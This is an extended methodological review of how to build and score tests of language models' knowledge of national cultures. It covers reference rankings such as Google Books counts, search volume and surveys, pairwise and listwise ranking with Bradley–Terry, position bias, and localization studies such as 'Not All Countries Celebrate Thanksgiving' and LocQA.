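People who write about their country for outsiders may choose what outsiders already associate with it. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, make this criticism of BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries. BLEnD reuses questions by translating them and changing the name of the country. Branco and colleagues argue that a question such as how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day invites a picturesque stock answer. Reusing questions this way also produced one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. They give examples like these but did not count how many of BLEnD's questions have the problem.

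For their own test, Branco and colleagues used questions about Portugal proposed by nine students aged 19 to 25, of which 327 made the final set. Anyone who had grown up in Portugal was supposed to know the answer, and the question could not mention the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36 percent right, and 78 percent when told to assume a Portuguese context. On 232 questions adapted from BLEnD, it got about 55 percent with or without that instruction, presumably because most of those questions already name the country.

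Much of the new test's difficulty therefore comes from having to work out which country a question is about. Branco and colleagues point out that their test separates a Llama model with extra training in Portuguese from the original much better than the BLEnD questions do. The retrained 70-billion-parameter model led the original by 14 points without the instruction, but fell slightly behind with it, at 61 percent to 63. The extra training seems to have changed the model's default country without adding much knowledge of Portugal. Scores are also low partly by design, because the guidelines called for questions that ChatGPT would ideally get wrong.

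A list can also be lopsided because one contributor supplied too much of it. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. They found that 117 of the questions (2.70 percent) were about when Colombian municipalities, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, were founded, and they traced these questions to a single contributor.

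SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, 8.4 percent of the total, but 128 of them are about Colombia. Without those, the share falls to 5.4 percent. Counting the countries covered would not have revealed this concentration. If a model had memorized Colombian founding dates, its score would greatly overstate its knowledge of the Global South. To prevent this, a test's designers can limit how many items one person contributes and tabulate the items by country, topic and type of question before running any model.

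### Comparing measures of popularity

Once the items are settled, the test needs a reference ranking. The usual measures record the behaviour of quite different groups of people.

| Measure | Whose behaviour it records | Language and period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | Authors and publishers | Eight languages in Google Books, mainly since 1800 | A book that nobody read counts as much as a bestseller |
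| Search volume | People who use the search engine | Any language; Google Trends starts in 2004 | People search for what they need to look up |
| Wikipedia article length | Volunteer editors | One language edition, on the day of the download | One enthusiast can write a long article |
| Wikipedia page views | Readers of one language edition | One language edition, over the chosen months | Readers in different countries share an edition |
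| Counts in training text | People whose writing the developer collected | Often mostly English, up to the date of collection | A biased model can get a high score |
| Sales and streaming charts | Customers of the shops or services | Usually one country, week by week | A few heavy users can push an item up |
| Surveys of residents | The people who answer | The questionnaire's language, at the time of the survey | Expensive, and imprecise for little-known items |

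Search volume can be broken down by country, which most other free measures can't do well. But it reflects curiosity and practical need as well as familiarity. People look up the date of Easter because it changes every year, but have no reason to look up the date of Christmas. Google's figures are also a poor measure of popularity in mainland China, where Google is blocked.

Wikipedia page views count the people who read about an item but don't show where they live. Readers in Spain, Mexico and Argentina all use the Spanish edition, and views of the English article on a Nigerian festival may come from Lagos, London or Ohio. Article length is an even weaker measure of popularity because it reflects how much editors wrote, not how many people read it.

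Scoring a model against how often each item appears in its training text would reward the bias the test is meant to detect, so these counts are best used only to explain why the model ranks items as it does. Page views can't replace the counts, at least for obscure items, because Mozafari and colleagues found that the two match only weakly for rare entities.

Charts are more useful for measuring what people buy or play than what they know. Almost everyone can sing "Happy Birthday to You", for example, but hardly anyone streams it. Christmas songs also rise and fall with the season, so December and June charts will give different rankings. For food, supermarket sales leave out most of what people cook from basic ingredients.

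Only a survey measures directly how many residents have heard of something. The survey should ask whether respondents have heard of each item, because they may take "popular" to mean "well liked". Adding a few invented festivals to the list will show how many respondents claim to know things that don't exist. Surveys are imprecise for little-known items. If 40 people out of 1,000 know one festival and 50 know another, chance could easily explain the difference. An online panel may also leave out older and rural people, who in some countries know the traditional festivals best.

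A full survey for every country will often be too expensive. A reasonable compromise is to survey residents about a random sample of items and check how well a cheaper measure predicts their answers. The sample should include obscure items, which Jiang and Joshi's check with six Americans left out.

### Google Books and its critics

Book counts have been debated in print more than the other measures, because thousands of studies have used Google's word frequencies to trace cultural change. In *on the imperfection of the google dataset and imperfection in general*, published the month Google released its Ngram Viewer, Underwood (2010) defended the tool against early critics. He argued that scanning errors in English books after 1820 were too small to matter if the question involved very large numbers of examples. An obscure festival is mentioned too rarely to meet that condition. The viewer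 displays a phrase only if at least 40 books contain it, according to the reference entry *Google Books Ngram Viewer*. Just above that limit, one new book can visibly change the count.

*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) makes the best-known critique, which applies even without scanning errors: the collection works like a library with one copy of each book. Lanny Budd, for example, is the hero of 11 novels that Upton Sinclair published between 1940 and 1953. In the English fiction collection, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. The counts can also understate popularity. "Frodo" appears in the 1950s and then declines with a few revivals, but a count of books cannot show how many people were reading Tolkien.

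Pechenick and colleagues also showed that scientific writing takes up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. "Figure" with a capital letter, as in the caption of a diagram, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. In a holiday test, a ritual that interests anthropologists could therefore outrank a festival that millions of people attend. Pechenick and colleagues recommend using only the 2012 version of the fiction collection unless a study corrects for such biases. That would reduce the problem of academic writing, but the fiction collection doesn't separate American from British books, so a test like CPopQA couldn't distinguish between its American and British audiences.

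Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, accept much of the criticism and suggest that researchers compare several languages, check results against the fiction collection, include synonyms and inflected forms, and adjust for the growing number of books. The advice on inflected forms matters most here, because counting only the dictionary form would badly underestimate the popularity of a holiday whose name changes with the grammar of the sentence. For example, the German dictionary translation of "saint" is "Heiliger", but the form "Heiligen" is about 13 times as frequent in German books.

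Solovyev (2024) gives a stronger defence in *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution*, arguing that Google greatly improved the data in its 2012 and 2019 versions. This is a fair answer to complaints about misread letters and wrong publication dates. It doesn't answer Pechenick and colleagues, who had already tested the 2012 version. Their main objection was that the data don't show how many people read each book. Solovyev also describes a case where "family" became more frequent while divorces increased, which shows only that authors were writing about families more.

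The critics have the better case on popularity. Book counts can show what authors wrote about, and large differences between common names probably reflect real differences in popularity, but the counts are poor evidence for ranking two little-known festivals. They are also unavailable for many audiences. Google covers English, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Italian, Russian and Spanish, but not Japanese, Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese. National libraries can sometimes fill the gap. For example, the *NDL Ngram Viewer* from Japan's National Diet Library gives yearly counts of words in Japanese publications. Anyone using Google's counts should record the version, because Google (2024) added a new dataset in July 2024 and warns that charts change as it adds books and improves its scanning.

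### Asking people what matters in their culture

None of these measures shows how important an item is to the people whose culture it belongs to. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) approached that question by surveying 5,629 people in 13 countries, and they used the answers from nine of those countries. Participants wrote in their own words which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture. One person in France named bread, wine, cheese, the beret and a grumbling tone of voice, and one in Germany listed Christmas lights, a Hamburg funfair and painted Easter eggs.

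A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into 11 categories, plus "other" for whatever didn't fit. An answer could receive several labels. The researchers then ranked the categories in each country by their percentage of all the labels there, not by the percentage of people who mentioned them.

| Category | Average share (%) | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2 | Japan, 55.6 | Brazil, 31.7 |
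| Social practices and customs | 14.2 | Indonesia, 21.3 | Italy, 6.6 |
| Cuisine | 7.2 | France, 14.3 | India, 1.4 |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7 | Brazil, 11.6 | Mexico, 2.0 |
| Communication | 6.2 | South Korea, 13.7 | India, 0.6 |
| Performance and art | 5.9 | Italy, 12.1 | Japan, 2.2 |
| Important figures | 3.4 | South Korea, 6.7 | India, 1.2 |
| Religious rituals | 3.4 | India, 9.9 | South Korea, 0.8 |
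| Events | 2.9 | Brazil, 7.5 | South Korea, 0.2 |
| Fashion and style | 1.5 | Indonesia, 6.2 | Brazil, 0.0 |
| Sports | 0.5 | Brazil, 2.4 | four countries, 0.0 |

Surprisingly, buildings and places come first in every country. The wording of the question may explain some of this, since "artifacts" appears first in it. The labelling is also uncertain. Members of the team checked 258 answers and found 97 percent of the labels accurate, but they used Google Translate for languages they didn't speak well. A Japanese answer about shrines, visits to graves and the Obon festival received labels for architecture, events, customs and values, but none for religious rituals. The labelling prompt in the paper's appendix allows only one category per answer, so it can't be exactly the procedure that produced these results.

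To compare models with the survey, MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 85 prompt templates about a country's culture. They ran each template five times on each of three models, which gave 425 responses per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked which of the 11 categories each response mentioned. They then added up the marks for each category and divided by the total to get a profile comparable to the survey's.

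GPT-4o matched the survey best for France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it best for the other six countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku matched it worst for all nine. GPT-4o and Claude matched the survey less well for countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones could produce or hide such a pattern.

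MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also found that all three models' responses covered the categories much more evenly than the survey participants' answers did. They compare this to a tourist's view of a culture, which misses the priorities of the people who live there. But their method makes an even spread almost unavoidable. It counts a category only once per response, so if responses mention four categories on average, no category can have more than a quarter of the total. Architecture could match its 45 percent share in the survey only if the average response mentioned no more than about two categories, and a description of a country's culture that runs to several paragraphs will usually mention more.

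The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, a correlation of about 0.97 between the errors of any two models. The researchers calculated these errors by subtracting the survey's shares from each model's shares, and they attribute the correlation to a common bias from the models' training. But all three sets of errors contain the same survey figures, and the very large share for architecture dominates them. Three models that had nothing in common except long, wide-ranging answers would also show a high correlation. The comparison with a tourist's view also fits the survey poorly, since the residents themselves mentioned buildings and places far more often than values.

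The survey can still help someone build a test. Equal numbers of food and festival questions would suit some countries better than others, since cuisine made up 14 percent of the labels in France and about 1 percent in India. The answers also name particular items, so a test builder could use the same open question to get a list of items and a rough measure of their importance, if enough people in each country answered it.

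### Names, ties and shared items

Whichever measure a researcher chooses, the counts need some preparation before they can serve as a reference ranking.

1. Make one entry for each item and list all its names under it, including other spellings (Diwali and Deepavali, Hanukkah and Chanukah), inflected forms and names in other languages. Two native speakers of each language should check the list independently, as Younes and Reips did for their translations.

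2. Use a translated name only if people in the audience country use it for that item. Stepanyan and colleagues keep "kimono" in English because "dress" would refer to something else. If no accepted translation exists, count the original name.

3. Where possible, count each text once, even if it uses several names. Otherwise an article that introduces "Spring Festival, also known as Chinese New Year" will count twice.

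4. Read a random sample of about 100 matches for any name that could refer to something else. If 60 of them are about the right item, multiply the total by 0.6. If only two or three are, as seems likely for India's Independence Day in American books, the estimate is too rough and the item should come out of the ranking.

5. Decide how large a difference has to be before one item counts as more popular, and do this before running any model. A simple check is to repeat the count on a different set of years or on half the survey sample. If two items change places, treat them as tied and don't ask a model to order them.

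6. Give an item that several countries celebrate, such as Christmas or Eid al-Fitr, more than one home country, and leave it out of any total that compares countries. A local custom can often replace it. New Year's Eve belongs to no single country, but eating twelve grapes at midnight is a Spanish tradition. Ohashi and Iyatomi's country scores can help to find shared items, and residents should confirm them.

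## Asking a model for a ranking and scoring the answer

A tester can get a ranking from a model by asking it to score each item, choose between two items at a time, or put a whole list in order, as in CPopQA. The same model can rank the same items differently depending on the method, and the methods require very different amounts of computation.

### Scores, pairs and lists

Scoring takes one prompt per item, so 400 festivals need 400 prompts. The main difficulty is that models reuse a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to score political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. If a model gives twelve festivals the same score, a tester can't tell which of them it would rank as best known.

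Licht and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probability the model assigned to each number, not just the number it printed. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.1, the weighted score is 7.2. Plain scores did worse than pairwise choices, but weighted scores did as well or better when the prompt included five solved examples. With Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, the weighted scores for advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human judgements, compared with 0.87 for pairwise choices. Companies often don't reveal all of these probabilities, so a tester may have to average repeated answers instead.

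*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* also tested ten open models on pairs of items, comparing rivers by length, cities by population and so on. The numbers the models gave for each item separately put the pairs in the right order more often than their direct choices did. The method slightly favored the numbers, because when an answer contained several, the researchers used the one closest to the truth.

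This advantage may not carry over to popularity. A model can memorize the length of a river, but hardly any source gives the share of Mexicans who have heard of a particular festival. The attribute closest to popularity in that study was a person's number of social media followers, and the models' numbers were least accurate for that attribute.

Ranking a whole list takes only one prompt, which shows the model all the competing items together. But the model can leave items out, repeat them or add new ones, so the tester needs a rule for handling such answers before starting.

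### Turning choices into a ranking

The usual way to combine pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive number, called its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. Suppose festivals A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A should then beat B in 4/6 of the answers, or 67 percent. B should beat C in 2/3, also 67 percent, and A should beat C in 4/5, or 80 percent. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions.

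A tester starts with the answers and has to work back to the strengths. Say that a model compares each pair 30 times, and that A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and A beats C 24 times. A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. A standard method gives all the items equal strengths at first and then updates each one repeatedly:

new strength = wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons with that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)).

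The updates converge to strengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the formula for A gives 44 / (30/6 + 30/5) = 44/11 = 4, so A's strength no longer changes. The same is true of B and C.

If the model compares every pair equally often, ranking the items by their number of wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry can give a different order when a tester uses only some of the pairs, because it counts a win against a famous festival for more than a win against an obscure one. When the model calls two items equal, each can get half a win, as in *RankJudge* (2026), a test of models that judge conversations.

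A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 400 items make 79,800 pairs, and asking about each pair three times in both orders would take 478,800 prompts. A sample of pairs can be enough. In the human judgements that Licht and colleagues used as their reference, each text appeared in about 20 to 38 comparisons on average. At 20 comparisons per item, 400 items need only 4,000 pairs. A test of 30 festivals from one country has 435 pairs, or 2,610 prompts with both orders and three repeats, which is few enough to run without sampling.

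Lists are another way to save, since an ordered list of five items implies ten pairwise results. These results aren't independent, because one misplaced item can affect four of them. In simulations, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) found that pairs taken from lists gave worse rankings than the same number of separate comparisons, although lists were more cost-efficient.

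A tester can also analyse whole lists with the Plackett–Luce model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from the whole list, then from the items that remain, and so on. If items A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38 percent.

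### The order of the items

Models often choose an item because of its place in the prompt. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found that order had the strongest effect of the shortcuts it measured, ahead of fame, in every model. The small Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to answer correctly when the right item was in the position the model tended to choose.

The remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and count a changed answer as a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) asked six models which of two school texts was easier to understand. Gemma-3-4B chose whichever text came first in 78 percent of the pairs, so a test with only one order would have been nearly useless. With both orders combined, its ranking correlated with teachers' judgements at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its answer on only 22 percent of pairs, scored almost the same, at 0.69.

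Most changed answers came from pairs of texts that the teachers had rated as similar, where a mistake has little effect on the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer in both orders for 66 percent of the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings and 96 percent of the quarter with the farthest. Brocai and Becker combined these results with those from a second set of texts, made up of student essays. Consistency on the farthest pairs predicted ranking accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 12 combinations of model and text set, but a high overall rate of changed answers is not enough to dismiss a model's ranking.

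If a tester uses the model's probabilities instead of its choices, inconsistency between the two orders can be less obvious. A model might give A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns against putting such figures directly into Bradley–Terry. Averaging the two probabilities, which gives 0.7 here, removes a constant preference for one position.

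Asking a model to rank a whole list has the same weakness. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small open models lists of 25 films or books to rank for a particular user, and shuffled each list 20 times. On average, two rankings of the same list put 79 to 85 percent of pairs in the same order, depending on the model and the type of item. Combining the rankings from three shuffles raised this to between 86 and 90 percent.

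A slower method was even more consistent. The model picked the best item, the researchers removed it and shuffled the rest, and the model picked again until the list was empty. Agreement rose to between 88 and 92 percent, but each list took 25 steps. The model was hardly any better at including items the user would later choose in its top five. Testers have to measure consistency and accuracy separately, because a ranking can be consistent and still wrong.

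### How closely OLMo's rankings follow its training text

The OLMo study by Mozafari and colleagues used both scores and pairwise choices to measure the popularity of 2,000 entities. These were people, locations, organizations, works of art and products, with 200 popular and 200 rare ones of each type. Indexing the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text took 16 large computers a week.

The researchers then ranked the 400 entities of each type by Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024, when the training text ends. They asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and averaged three answers. Finally, they asked the models which of two entities was more popular, took the majority of three answers for each pair, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking.

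The paper keeps only 400 of the 5,000 entities sampled per type because comparing every pair from the full sample would have taken about 750 million prompts, instead of about 4.8 million. Both totals are consistent with showing each pair in both orders, although the paper doesn't mention doing so.

The table gives each ranking's correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types:

| Ranking | All entities | Popular entities | Rare entities |
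|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |

Pairwise choices matched exposure better than direct scores throughout, and Mozafari and colleagues conclude that they reveal a model's sense of popularity more faithfully. But the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions. Each direct score was based on three answers, while each entity's place in the pairwise ranking was based on comparisons with 399 others. Models also had to justify their pairwise choices briefly but were told not to justify their scores. A fairer comparison would use the same number of answers for both methods and give models the same chance to explain.

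The sample contains only the two extremes of exposure, so separating the popular half from the rare half would be enough to give an overall correlation of about 0.75. The smaller model's direct scores fell below that level.

The larger model's pairwise ranking must also have placed some rarely mentioned entities above frequently mentioned ones. If it had separated the two halves perfectly, its correlations within the halves would have given an overall correlation of about 0.85, but the actual figure was 0.795.

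Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. Showing this requires the correlation between the judgements and page views, which the paper doesn't give. Its main table compares everything with exposure. The correlation with exposure is 0.795 for the larger model's judgements and 0.755 for page views. If both were calculated on the same entities, the missing correlation could be anywhere from 0.20 to nearly 1. If it were above 0.795, the larger model's judgements would follow page views more closely than exposure.

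The paper's claim about rare entities goes furthest beyond its evidence. It attributes the models' judgements of these entities primarily to how often they appear in the training text, but a correlation of 0.308 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in rank. For rare people, the larger model's correlation was only 0.137. The low figure for page views, 0.101, shows that page views order these entities differently from training-text counts, which doesn't make page views a bad measure of fame. When two entities both have very few mentions, the difference between their counts may be mostly chance.

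The study doesn't break down its results by country, and its prompts don't name an audience. A version for festivals would need to include items from the middle of the exposure range as well as the extremes, and report results separately for each home country.

### Setting up a test for one country

The question should name the audience and avoid the ambiguous word "popular". A suitable question is "Which of these two festivals have more people living in Peru heard of?" The reference ranking has to measure the same thing, ideally through a survey of residents.

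Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, illustrate what can go wrong when the question and the reference don't match. They told six models to take the perspective of each of 18 countries and rank 16 topics by how interesting people there find them. The reference was the number of questions users in each country had posted about each topic on Yahoo! Answers. The models' overall correlations with these counts ranged from −0.29 for GPT-4o to 0.17 for Llama-3-8B.

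People may post many questions about business because they need advice, and few about music because they already know what they like, so these results may not reflect a failure to understand the countries. The scores are also noisy, because a random ranking of 16 topics typically has a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative, with any reference ranking. If the topics come out in a similar order everywhere, testing 18 countries reduces this noise less than it seems to.

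Repeating an identical prompt shows only how much the model's answers vary at random, so it is better to vary the wording too. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* used six wordings for each pair, three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller, and tried each wording with the two items in both orders. Models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller item, although the gap was negligible for the largest Qwen model. A festival test could similarly ask which of two festivals fewer people have heard of.

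In the same study, Llama-3-8B failed to give a usable number in 11.4 percent of cases on average, and in 47.6 percent for the worst of the ten attributes, yet almost all its pairwise choices were usable. The researchers dropped the failures from every score. In a country test, doing so could make a model look better on the countries it knows least, if it declines to answer about their obscure festivals. The tester should report the share of unusable answers for each country and give the results both with the affected pairs left out and with them counted as ties.

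Every correlation also needs a margin of error, and the bootstrap is a simple way to get one. It draws a new set of festivals at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the correlations gives the range. Redrawing the survey respondents in each round also accounts for uncertainty in the reference ranking.

### Measuring the direction of the errors

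Comparing a model's ranking with one from a country's residents shows how much the two differ but not why. A second, worldwide ranking can show whether the model favours items that are famous abroad. To build it, the tester could survey people in several countries and give each country equal weight, leaving out the home country so that its residents' answers don't enter both rankings.

The *signed rank error* of an item is its rank among residents minus its rank in the model's answer. The error is positive if the model ranks the item higher than residents do and negative if it ranks the item lower. The errors in a ranking always add up to zero, so their average is useless, and the important thing is which items have positive errors.

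Here is an invented example with five festivals from one country and two models, both asked what residents have heard of:

| Festival | Residents' rank | Worldwide rank | Model X | Error of X | Model Y | Error of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwinter feast | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harvest fair | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | −3 |
| Founders' Day | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| Mask parade | 4 | 1 | 1 | +3 | 3 | +1 |
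| River race | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

Both models are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.4 with the residents' ranking and seven of the ten pairs in the residents' order. But X moved the mask parade, the festival best known abroad, from fourth place to first, and its correlation with the worldwide ranking is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for Y. Y mainly put the harvest fair too low, perhaps because it had no information about it, and the other festivals moved up as a result.

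The difference is clearest when the pairs are split by whether residents and the rest of the world agree on the order. They agree on six pairs and disagree on four. X matches the residents on all six agreed pairs but on only one of the four disputed pairs. Y matches them on four of the agreed pairs and three of the disputed ones. A model that guessed would get about half of each group right, so accuracy well below 50 percent on the disputed pairs is good evidence of a bias towards items that are famous worldwide.

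Five festivals are far too few for a real test, because a random ranking of five items typically has a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, with any reference ranking. For 30 items, the figure is about 0.19. The two reference rankings also have to disagree on enough pairs, and CPopQA's American and British rankings differ on only 7 percent.

### Errors that only look like bias

Signed errors can mislead when a model is guessing. In the example, a guessing model would place every festival third on average, so its average error would be +1 for the mask parade and −2 for the midwinter feast. Guessing makes festivals that residents rank low seem overrated, and if such a festival is also famous abroad, the error looks like popularity bias. A tester should subtract the error that guessing would produce, which leaves X with an excess of 2 places for the mask parade and Y with none.

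The multiple-choice questions of Abdallah and colleagues have a similar problem. When all three wrong options were more famous than the right one, 99.8 percent of the models' errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly went to a more famous option. A model choosing at random would have produced the same pattern, since every wrong option was more famous. Comparing accuracy across settings is more informative. Llama-3-8B got 45.5 percent right in the first setting and 44.9 percent when the right answer was the most famous option.

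Errors in the residents' ranking can also look like popularity bias. Suppose a small survey puts two festivals in the wrong order by chance, while the worldwide ranking has them in the right order. A well-informed model will then agree with the worldwide ranking and appear biased. To prevent this, the tester can use half of the respondents to find the pairs that residents and the worldwide ranking order differently, and the other half to score the model's answers.

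The disputed pairs may also just be harder to order. Two festivals that are almost equally well known in Peru can easily appear in the opposite order in the worldwide ranking, and they would be hard for any model to order. A fair test compares disputed and undisputed pairs with similar gaps in the residents' survey.

If X still does badly on the disputed pairs, it may have ignored the words "living in Peru" and answered for the world in general. The tester can check by repeating the questions with "people worldwide" as the audience. If the answers hardly change, X isn't adjusting to the audience. Otherwise it is, and its remaining errors come from misjudging what Peruvians have heard of.

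## Checking whose culture a model offers when no country is named

A ranking test gives the model the items and tells it which audience to consider. Chatbot users usually provide neither when they ask for a birthday song or ten festivals in whatever language they speak, so the answer depends on which country the model defaults to. A listing test records that default.

The right default depends on the request. Someone who asks in Korean for ten public holidays probably wants Korean ones, but if they ask for ten mountains, they may well want Everest and Kilimanjaro.

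### "List 10" in eleven languages

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known listing test, reported in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*. They asked three OpenAI models to list ten public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical events and mountains. They wrote the requests in English and translated them into ten other languages. To imitate ordinary users, they typed the questions into OpenAI's web pages and gave no hint of a country.

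Their *In-Culture Score* is the number of items, out of ten, that belong to the culture of the question's language, according to Wikipedia. An item can belong to several cultures, so New Year's Day earns a point in all eleven languages. Thanksgiving earns one only in English, because English is an official language of every country that Wikipedia listed as celebrating it.

When asked in Chinese for public holidays, ChatGPT listed New Year's Day, Valentine's Day, Women's Day, April Fools' Day, St Patrick's Day, Thanksgiving, Christmas, Halloween, Lunar New Year and Independence Day on 4 July. This list scored 3, presumably for New Year's Day, Women's Day (a half-day holiday for women in China) and Lunar New Year. The list does not include the Dragon Boat and Mid-Autumn festivals, which are both public holidays in China.

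ChatGPT's average score over the eight topics was 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the ten other languages. The 1.4 looks slightly too high, since the tables omit Hindi and the scores for the other nine languages average 1.1. ChatGPT named no songs from the language's own culture in any of those nine.

The table shows the scores by topic. The columns for other languages are averages of the nine detailed scores.

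| Topic | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, other languages | GPT-4, other languages | text-davinci-003, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Songs | 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Books | 9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Films | 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Celebrities | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Heroes | 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| History | 6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Mountains | 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

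Each model listed 720 items across the nine languages. Of these, 221 counted as local for the older text-davinci-003, 82 for ChatGPT and 81 for GPT-4, so the clear gap is between text-davinci-003 and the two later models. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the worst problem of the three, but it listed only one fewer local item than ChatGPT.

### Naming the culture

Wang and colleagues then began each request with the words "In the culture of" and the name of the language. ChatGPT's score outside English rose to 9.9 out of 10, so it already had enough knowledge of local holidays, songs and books to fill the lists, but had not used it when the culture was unnamed. Veselovsky and colleagues later named this difference between answers with and without a named culture the explicit–implicit localization gap. Each list needs only ten items, though, so a model could fill it without any knowledge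 of a country's smaller festivals.

A vaguer instruction, to consider the culture associated with the language of the question, didn't help. The score for non-English questions was 1.1, and the score for English questions fell to 2.0. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT kept replying that as an AI it had no specific culture.

They also tested ERNIE Bot, a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu trained on similar amounts of Chinese and English text. It scored 7.6 in Chinese, where GPT-4 scored 1.8, and 6.0 in English, where GPT-4 scored 7.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. They may be right, but Baidu presumably also post-trained ERNIE with Chinese users in mind, and comparing two companies' products can't separate the two causes.

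### What the In-Culture Score misses

Many of ChatGPT's points for holidays come from days that much of the world observes. Its German list scored 3, evidently for Christmas, New Year's Day and Carnival. Without Christmas and New Year's Day, it would have scored 1. Songs have no equivalent of New Year's Day, which may partly explain why they scored zero.

The rest of the German list includes Thanksgiving, the Fourth of July and St Patrick's Day, but also Diwali, Lunar New Year, Eid al-Fitr and Lathmar Holi, an Indian spring festival, so it doesn't look especially English. ChatGPT's English list also included Diwali, Lunar New Year and Bastille Day. ChatGPT seems to have treated the request as one for holidays from around the world, with a heavy American share. The In-Culture Score can't distinguish a list like this from one made up entirely of American holidays. Wang and colleagues also charted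 the share of English-culture answers and found it higher than the local share, which is better evidence of English dominance than a low In-Culture Score. Holidays common to both cultures presumably count towards both figures.

The ten items in a list are also closer to one observation than to ten. text-davinci-003 listed ten local mountains in Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, and no more than two in any of the other five languages. It listed ten local songs in Chinese and none in the other eight languages. The first few items apparently set the pattern for the whole list, so a topic with nine languages provides about nine observations, not 90.

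Wang and colleagues repeated the requests three times with later versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and few scores changed by more than a point. Random variation is therefore a smaller concern than wording, because they used only one wording per topic. The Japanese request in the paper uses a Chinese term for public holidays where a Japanese speaker would write a different word. The model text-davinci-003 still answered with ten Japanese holidays, but the other two models might have done better with a more natural request.

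Treating a language as a culture causes a different kind of error. If a Nigerian or a Briton asks in English and the model answers with Thanksgiving, it earns a full point for naming another country's holiday. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one language can cover many cultures, but leave the differences within a language to later work.

### LocQA: questions that leave the country out

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied those differences with questions that have checkable answers. "What is the emergency phone number?" has a correct answer in every country, but a model asked in French could answer for France, Haiti or Mali. Their test, LocQA, has 44 such questions in 12 languages. For each language, annotators found the correct answers for the countries where at least a million people speak it natively. That gave 20 places for Spanish, seven each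 for English and French, and one each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese.

This makes 49 combinations of language and place, and multiplying by 44 gives the 2,156 questions in the paper's abstract. But a model answers each of the 44 questions only once per language, so it receives 528 prompts. Most concern laws, schools, time zones and similar topics. Apart from one about the national anthem, no question asks for a song, a holiday or a dish. LocQA therefore shows which country a model assumes, but readers have to infer what that means for culture-specific items.

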